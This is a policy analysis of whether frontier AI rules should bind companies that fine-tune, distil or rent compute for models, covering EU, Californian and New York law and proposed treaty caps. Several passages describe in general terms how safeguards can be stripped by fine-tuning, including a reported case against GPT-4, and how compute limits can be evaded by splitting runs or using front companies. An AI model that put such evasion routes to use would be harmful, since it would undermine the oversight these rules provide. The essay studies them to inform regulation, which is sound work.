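# Extending limits on frontier AI to those who fine-tune models or rent computing power

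## Which limits exist, and how others can get around them

A frontier AI limit is a rule that caps the training compute, capabilities or availability of the most capable AI models, or attaches duties to them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have so far written such rules mainly for the few companies that train the largest models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call that a sensible starting point because those companies generally have the resources to reduce risks. But other organisations adapt the models, copy them, or rent computing power to build something similar, and some may reach the capability that worried lawmakers without coming under the rules.

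### One coding model and the companies behind it

Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, shows who these organisations are. A chip seller such as Nvidia supplies processors for data centres, and a cloud provider rents out the computing power to a tenant. For Composer 2, the tenant was Cursor, and Fireworks AI, which hosts models and training jobs for other companies, took the cloud provider's role. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes Moonshot the original developer and Cursor the modifier. The end user is a programmer who asks Composer 2 to fix a bug. Cursor is both tenant and modifier, so a duty on either group would apply to it, but for different reasons.

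Cursor could do this because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and change it. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described Cursor's access through Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

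Cursor made the changes in two phases, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. It first continued pre-training on material with a heavy share of code. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data. Cursor then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both phases count as fine-tuning in the broad sense of further training an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training took.

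The word "usually" matters because there are exceptions, such as Cursor's Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a Cursor employee, Lee Robinson, attributed roughly a quarter of the pre-training to the base model and the rest to Cursor. It is unclear whether he meant pre-training alone or all of the compute, but either way Cursor did a great deal of the work. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 44.2 for the company's previous model and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though a company's test of its own product is weak evidence. An independent ranking of its successor, Composer 2.5, is somewhat better evidence. Cursor built that model from the same Kimi weights by the same recipe, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

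Cursor's method also fits a wider shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Modifiers can work at both stages.

Distillation lets a developer build on a model without having its weights. The developer collects a strong model's outputs and trains another model on them, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Any customer who can send the strong model enough questions can collect these outputs.

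### Threshold duties, access limits and hard caps

The rules differ in what happens when someone reaches the limit, and in whether they are law. Most of them measure training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, the same chips would need nearly two years for 10^24 FLOP, nineteen years for 10^25 and almost two centuries for 10^26.

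Existing law imposes threshold duties, under which a developer may cross the line but then owes something to the public or the regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must, among other things, evaluate the model and protect it against cyberattack. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

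California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

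Legislators left smaller and later developers out on purpose. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the concessions to SB 53's opponents, including the exclusion of models below the compute threshold and an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse of their models, but Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 imposes no such downstream liability. In the statute's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

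Developers also set access limits. A company may keep the weights on its servers, train the model to refuse certain requests, forbid some uses in its terms of service, or reserve the strongest version for approved customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025. These are private rules that a company can rewrite, but they now have some legal force in California, where a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The state still largely lets the company decide how strict its framework is.

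Hard caps, which so far exist only as proposals, would go much further and forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, whatever precautions the developer took. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight texts on international AI agreements and finds that four give a figure. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest cap, in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" at 10^25 FLOP. The loosest caps, a thousand times higher than the strictest, are in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

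| Limit | Status | Line (training compute) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate and secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a binding safety framework for large developers |
| Developers' access limits | Company policy and contract | None in common | Refusals, bans on certain uses, withheld weights |
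| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | Prohibition; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition; licences from 10^25 and for modifications that raise capability |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition; licences from 10^25 |

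No government is close to adopting any of the caps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international compute proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist. Their draft does, however, explicitly cover people who modify existing models. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, and it treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training", which has the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many with published weights. They reason that nobody could stop people from using those models, but governments could still stop large modifications.

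Lawmakers care about capability and use compute as a stand-in for it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers no one has thought of, while a regulator can count operations and act early. Both arguments are reasonable, but a compute rule fails wherever someone gains capability without using the compute that the rule counts.

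### Four routes around a limit

A modifier can take a model that the rules permit and make it more capable. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. If a modifier added three times that much compute to a model of this size, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and about a sixth of California's. Whether that total matters depends on who has to add the two amounts together. SB 53 counts the original run plus later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear from that wording whether a modifier must include compute that another company spent. The EU's guidance asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original compute. A modifier can also add capability without training. Williams and colleagues include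 "scaffolding" among a modifier's methods, meaning software around the model that gives it tools or breaks its work into steps, which adds no training compute.

Removing safeguards, by contrast, can make a model riskier without making it more capable. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier who overrides that training. This change takes so little compute that a compute threshold barely registers it, though the exact amount is a question for the fine-tuning experiments. The developer's own access limit fails in this case, and with open weights the failure is almost irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

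Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can copy abilities from a model whose weights are withheld. The copier needs only an account, and its own training run may stay far below a compute threshold that the original model exceeds. California's definition does not mention the compute used to train the model that supplies the outputs. The copier gets some of the original's abilities but not necessarily all of them, so distillation probably spreads less capability than publishing the weights does. But it works on closed models, where access limits are otherwise most effective.

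The fourth route is to rent computing power that one may not buy. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but a tenant buys only hours on someone else's chips, perhaps in another country, and how far US rules cover such remote access is disputed. Renting can also defeat a cap on training, because a tenant could split one run among several providers, each of which would see only a modest job. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats such distributed training as one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on small, individually permitted clusters. The cap proposals give tenants rather little attention. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the eight texts would require compute providers to verify who is renting (know-your-customer rules), and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

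Two facts about the technology make all of these leaks harder to contain. First, trained models are easy to run and copy. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a small cluster to run, and the weights of the leading open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Regulators therefore have their best chance before and during training. Second, better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about two years at the slowest of those rates, or in about seven months at the fastest. A fixed threshold would therefore go out of date even if nobody tried to get around it, though the estimates vary too widely to predict how soon.

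### Evasion and ordinary business

Not everyone who uses these routes is trying to evade the limits. Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 with its developer's approval, and a hospital that adapts a model to medical work is probably doing what the original developer hoped for. Williams and colleagues distinguish intentional increases in risk, such as stripping out safeguards, from unintentional ones, where a legitimate improvement also turns out to be useful for harm. Someone who splits a training run to stay under a threshold, or who rents through a front company, belongs in the first group, but most people who modify models do not.

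A law-abiding modifier will count its compute and file a report if the law requires it, and it mainly needs a clear threshold and a duty it can afford to meet. An evader will not file anything, so to catch one, a regulator needs help from somebody who can see the activity from outside, such as the company that owns the machines.

Williams and colleagues consider placing the extra duty on the modifier, placing it on the original developer, or relying on guidance and clearer liability law without new regulation. They expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Others would place the duty on the cloud provider or the chip seller. The modifier knows what it changed but may know little about the original model. The original developer knows the model but cannot foresee every use that strangers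 will make of it. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a tenant does more easily than it can learn the purpose, and a chip seller may never deal with the tenant. The positions differ on whether any of these parties can do the job without placing an unreasonable burden on the many harmless modifiers and tenants.

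## The case for binding whoever modifies a model

One reason to place a duty on a company that modifies a model is that it is best placed to describe the change. It chose the extra training data, knows which abilities it was trying to improve, and can test the result. The original developer may never learn that the new version exists.

Rules on original developers also lose much of their effect if the law doesn't cover later changes to their models. A modifier could then train away refusals that the law required without either party breaking a rule. Williams and colleagues count this among the main problems that modifiers pose for lawmakers.

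In the EU, the duties that come with modifying a model already depend on who modifies it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties cover it. Another company that does identical training takes on those duties only if the training exceeds a compute threshold. That threshold never applies to the original developer, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

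Williams and colleagues see practical advantages too. A regulator could act against a risky modification without waiting for the original developer to step in. Well-meaning modifiers would know what the state expects of them. Even from a light duty, such as registering, regulators would learn who the modifiers are and what they do, which would help them decide whether heavier rules are worth the burden.

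The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A modifier who holds the weights can test the new version thoroughly and add safeguards, while the original developer has little oversight of what others do with published weights. The argument is weaker when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the original developer's service, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The European Commission would decide case by case who has modified the model in that situation, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

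However, a modifier that knows little about the original model may not know what effects its changes have had. Williams and colleagues point out that it may switch off safety features without noticing, and may lack the access needed to repair the damage. A duty to find and reduce risks is therefore fair only if the modifier can get the relevant documents from the original developer.

### Selecting a few modifiers among thousands

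There are also a great many modifiers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Williams and colleagues, who give these figures, say modifiers range from individuals and academics to multinational companies and include some malicious actors.

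Imposing full safety duties on all of these people would be unworkable. Some would give up their projects, and others would ignore the law because they could not afford to comply or expected no one to check. The quality of safety cases might also suffer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and there may be too few experts to write or review thousands of them well.

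Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a modifier only if its changes create an unacceptable risk, or are sufficiently likely to, and if binding the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. To turn this into a rule, lawmakers need criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and do not sweep in too many people. The paper gives examples of five kinds:

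- the modifier itself, such as its number of employees
- the modification, such as the compute it took
- the modified model, such as whether the original safety case still holds for it
- the original model, such as the compute used to train it
- the original developer, such as whether it permits large modifications.

None of these does well on all four counts. Headcount is easy to check but is a poor measure of risk, since a handful of people can fine-tune a powerful model. Whether the original safety case still holds is much closer to what lawmakers care about, but checking this takes skilled work, and the original developer may not have published a safety case. The original model's compute is a useful first filter because a change to a highly capable model is more likely to be dangerous. On its own, though, it would cover every hobbyist who adjusts a large open-weight model.

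Lawmakers could also use a general test, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe that its changes have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Such a test stays valid as techniques change, but it leaves people unsure whether the law applies to them. Williams and colleagues favour combining specific and general criteria.

Some of the duties being considered for modifiers are more demanding than others. A modifier might have to register before changing any model above a certain compute threshold, update the original developer's documentation, or report safety incidents to the authorities or the original developer. More demanding duties would include testing the new model and restoring safeguards that the modifier's training had weakened. Lawmakers could also ban particular acts, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

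These duties can build on work the original developer has already done. A modifier might only need to show that its version stays within the limits of the original safety case and add a few pages to the existing documentation. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that the duties are too burdensome, although it again depends on the original developer sharing what it knows.

### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

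The EU already binds some modifiers, and it selects them almost entirely by compute. The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that people may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". The Act does not specify when someone who does this becomes a provider, so the European Commission did so in its guidelines.

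EU product law may treat an existing product as new if someone has overhauled it to change its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission applies the same idea to AI models. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

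A modifier could rarely apply that test with confidence, so the Commission adds a numerical indicator. The change counts as significant if it took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Original developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

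A modifier's duties after passing the threshold depend on the model it started from. If the original has no systemic risk, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of those data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier gives the new version away under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions for that exemption, only the copyright policy and the data summary remain. These duties are reasonable but have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

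A modifier of a model with systemic risk has many more duties. The European Commission presumes that the new version also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The guidelines do not limit these safety duties to documenting the change. In its answers to common questions, the Commission does describe the duties for significant modifications as limited in that way, which is accurate for models without systemic risk.

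A modified model may also pose systemic risk when the original did not. Anyone who builds a model from existing weights must count the compute used to produce those weights toward the cumulative total, and this rule appears to cover fine-tuning. In the earlier example of a model like DeepSeek-R1, the modifier adds three times the original compute. That is nine times the one-third threshold, so the modifier becomes a provider. The total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP also exceeds 10^25, so the modifier must meet the safety duties as well.

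Cursor may be in a similar position with Composer 2. If its employee meant that the base model accounted for a quarter of all the compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot did. By the Commission's indicator, Cursor would then itself be a provider once it offered the model in the EU.

### Have the guidelines changed since 2025?

The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and the law firm CMS gives the same date in *General-purpose AI models*. An update by another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is almost certainly a slip rather than a sign of a new version. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 24 July 2025, already includes the one-third rule. The Mayer Brown text, which the legal news site Mondaq republished in full, describes no change for modifiers. In late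 August 2026, the European Commission's Swedish page for the guidelines still referred to 2 August 2025 as a future date.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the AI Omnibus. The regulation postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

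The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can now impose fines. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

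### What the one-third rule catches

If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a company that modifies it becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original compute, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would have to be about 33 times larger to reach that threshold. Yet a company that trained a new language model from scratch with the same amount of compute would normally be a provider, because that amount is six times the 10^23 mark.

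The fallback values can change the result, as this comparison with a smaller model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP shows.

| Original model | Is its compute known? | Line for the modifier | 1% fine-tune | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | No, and no estimate possible | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^22 | No |
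| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | No, and no estimate possible | 3.3 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^22 | Yes |

In the last row, a 1% fine-tune turns the modifier into a provider only because the original developer didn't disclose the model's training compute. For the larger and more dangerous model, nondisclosure doesn't change the outcome of a 1% fine-tune. This difference seems to be an accident of the fallback values. The problem should be fairly rare, since anyone who knows a model's size and roughly how much data it was trained on can estimate the compute, but it gives modifiers a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

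The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If a model's training compute is estimated at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value may be anywhere between 4.2 and 7.8 × 10^25, so the one-third threshold may be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^25. A modifier who plans to use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure whether it will cross that threshold.

Suppose that three unrelated companies modify the larger model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The final version has taken 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP to train, almost twice the original amount. Does any of the three companies become a provider?

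None of the companies crosses the indicator's threshold. The Commission compares the compute used for "the modification" with the compute of "the original model", and the guidelines don't tell a modifier to add earlier modifiers' compute to its own. The first company uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 2 × 10^25. For the second, it is uncertain whether "the original model" means the one that started the chain or the one that the company received. If it means the starting model, the threshold is still 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means the version received, earlier compute counts towards that version's total, which is now 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold rises to 2.6 × 10^25. The third company also stays below the threshold on either reading. Inherited compute may therefore raise a modifier's threshold, but it is never counted as part of the modifier's own use.

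In the example, the original developer still owes its duties for the version it released. But if the original model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a modification can push it over the threshold and leave nobody with safety duties. For example, if a modifier adds 30% to the compute of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The modifier is not a provider by the indicator because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer does not have to count someone else's training as its own.

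Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that a smaller modification was significant, or that companies acting together had made a single modification. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. But to do any of this, it must first notice the model, and no one in the chain has a duty to report it.

Distillation also largely escapes the compute count. A developer who trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. If the new model is general-purpose, the developer is still an ordinary provider, but may well stay below the compute threshold for the safety duties.

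### Modifiers under Californian and New York law

California came close to adopting its own fine-tuning threshold. The final text of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. The original developer would have remained partly responsible for smaller fine-tunes.

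For a model at the bill's entry point of 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 is almost the same as the EU's, which would be 3.3 × 10^25. The gap widens as models grow. If the original took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use up to 2 × 10^26 before the EU's indicator applied, whereas SB 1047's threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^25. The vetoed bill was therefore stricter towards people who modify the largest models, where a mistake would probably matter most. Its threshold would also have been easier for modifiers to apply, because they would not have needed to know the original's exact compute.

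SB 53, the law that California passed instead, has no separate threshold for modifiers. Its wording on later changes leaves open whether a modifier must count the compute another company used, but its definition of a frontier developer suggests that it need not. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Each of the three companies in the example used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so none would qualify, even though the finished model is above California's threshold. On this reading, SB 53 binds a modifier only when its own training is on the scale of an original developer's, and a company could fine-tune a model far above 10^26 without having any obligations under the law.

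The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would have closed part of the gap that the EU and California leave open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The distillation clause may not have survived those amendments, and the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

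### Why count compute at all?

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Two companies can each use 6 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model, one to make it better at drafting contracts and the other to make it more useful for attacking a power grid. A compute threshold also almost entirely misses modifications that remove safeguards or add scaffolding.

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and defends it mainly on practical grounds. Many companies need to work out whether they are providers, so the test has to be simple to check. Compute combines a model's size and amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, whereas no one could list in advance all the abilities that make a model general-purpose. The Commission says it will keep looking for other measures that smaller companies could use, and that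 it may take benchmark results into account in future.

It also explains why the line is relative to the original model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of training examples, *D*. A modifier who trains the same model on *d* further examples uses compute in proportion to *N* × *d*. In the ratio of the two amounts, *N* cancels out:

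(*N* × *d*) / (*N* × *D*) = *d* / *D*

In effect, the rule therefore covers modifiers who used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission wants to treat the same modification alike on large and small models. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover it only on the large model, where it takes more compute.

This is a sensible way to compare the size of modifications, but it does not account for how dangerous they are. A large model is usually more capable, so the same amount of new data may produce something much more worrying than it would in a small one. The rule also does not treat all models equally. If two models are the same size but one was trained on four times as much data, its modifiers may use four times as much compute before they reach the threshold. Developers tend to train their strongest models on the most data, so the rule gives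 the most freedom to people who modify those models.

The Commission's best argument is that a model modified using more than a third of the compute that trained the original can be expected to differ significantly from it. That is plausible, so the rule will seldom burden someone who has made only a trivial change. But the argument gives no comparable reason to believe that changes below the threshold are insignificant, and the rule probably misses many significant ones.

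The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion for treating a modifier as a provider. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time. The Commission kept the initial scope narrow deliberately. In its answers to common questions, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and presents this as support for innovation. When the guidelines came out, the technology news site The Stack reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models, so a much lower threshold for modifiers could have covered far more people than the rules on original developers do.

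By the standards of Williams and colleagues, the one-third rule is fairly easy to measure and certainly not too inclusive, but it is a weak proxy for risk, and a group of companies can game it by dividing the work among themselves. A general criterion alongside the number would help with both weaknesses, and EU law already has one in the test of a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission expressly allows exceptions to the 10^23 mark in either direction, so a model below it may still be general-purpose, but it doesn't say the same about modifications below a third. It could do so without a change in the Act, and give a few examples, such as a fine-tune that removes a frontier model's refusals on biological weapons.

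## The case for binding the original developer

The EU's one-third rule leaves most modifiers without a provider's duties, so preventing dangerous modifications falls largely to the company that trained the original model. This arrangement has advantages, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they already employ people who test for dangerous abilities. They also decide what everyone else can do with the model. If a developer doesn't let customers fine-tune its newest closed model, none of them can. To get the same result by supervising modifiers, a regulator would have to deal with thousands of organisations.

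Williams and colleagues add that many developers already take some of the necessary precautions. Several say they watch for breaches of their terms, limit fine-tuning, and allow for later improvements when they assess a model's capabilities. A law could make these practices compulsory for all original developers, and modifiers would find standard conditions easier to follow than a different set at each company. The law would also stay narrow, because it would bind only companies that frontier rules already cover.

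### Why this duty may be necessary and still fall short

If a developer assesses only the model it releases, the assessment may soon be out of date because other people have modified the model. This is the main reason Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will need to account for modification when they regulate original developers. They would have developers identify which modifications could raise the risk to an unacceptable level and add safeguards where feasible. Developers would make these judgements themselves, with guidance from the authorities.

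They doubt that this will be enough, because a developer cannot foresee every modification and the regulator would still have no direct power over modifiers. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do, unless lawmakers hold responsible whoever has economic control.

Williams and colleagues would therefore keep the developer's duty and, if necessary, add one for a small group of modifiers. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was regulated and the modifier either had knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable.

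They would first monitor whether modified models cause harm, since there are few verifiable cases. That is sensible for harms that start small, such as fraud, but less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe.

### From terms of service to withheld weights

Contract terms are the mildest instrument. A developer can forbid certain modifications in its terms of service or licence, such as fine-tuning that weakens safeguards. Honest modifiers then know the limits, and the developer has grounds to close the account of anyone who crosses them. A contract can also require the modifier to pay any fine that the developer incurs. Terms are easy to write, but they stop only people who intend to keep them or who fear losing access. The developer of an open-weight model can't revoke access, so it would have to go to court to enforce them.

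Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its terms to exclude some customers because of who owns them. It already barred customers in China and certain other regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic reasoned that such owners may have to share data with their governments or help intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to improve rival models through distillation. A commentator quoted by TRT World called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

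An ownership rule can be hard to apply. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Beijing company controls the firm through the holding company, but its economic stake is only 36%. Anthropic's wider wording about control probably covers the firm, but Anthropic would need to know the whole ownership chain to tell.

The rule also excludes firms regardless of how they use Claude. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect. The rule may also have a strategic drawback. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of US products such as ChatGPT from China has spurred the growth of Chinese models. American developers cannot control who modifies those models.

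A developer has to check identities to enforce a rule about who may be a customer. OpenAI introduced such a check in 2025. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, an organisation can unlock some of the company's more advanced models if someone shows a government-issued ID from a supported country. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

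Lawmakers could go further and require developers to vet customers before letting them fine-tune, or at least before any large fine-tune. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to refuse a customer who broke the rules with another company's model, though this would need some kind of central register. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return, and they give investigators a name. But they reveal little about the customer's purpose, and the person who opens an account may not be the one who uses the model's answers. The checks also shut out customers who have no accepted identity document or don't want to give one to an AI company.

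A customer who fine-tunes a closed model supplies the examples, but the training runs on the developer's systems, so the developer can screen the examples beforehand and test the new model afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer might watch for training data on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and cut off customers who use it. The developer also needs to test the new model because ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals too. Some modifications will still get through. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions despite the company's defences.

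A developer can also limit how much fine-tuning it allows. Williams and colleagues give the example of a cap at 10% of the original training compute, with extra checks above it. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cap would be 6 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold at which the EU would treat the customer as a provider. This would limit large gains in capability, but it would do little to stop a modifier from removing the model's refusals, which takes far less compute.

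Screening and testing reduce customers' privacy. To screen a hospital's training examples, a developer has to examine data that may include patient records. An automatic filter may flag a vaccine laboratory's data as suspicious. Williams and colleagues warn that strict monitoring duties could encourage widespread surveillance, for instance if developers had to store conversations for long periods to prove compliance.

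Under staged release, which is stricter still, the developer first offers a model only to vetted users and widens access as it learns more. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. Willison (2026) reported that the company gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities became common.

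Access was still restricted in late November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations that pass a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences can use the latest version. Other customers get Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

This arrangement seems to affect ordinary users fairly little. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A scientist who works in a restricted area would notice a much larger difference. Vetted users give up some confidentiality, since Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. They may also lose access at short notice, as happened when US export controls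 applied to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

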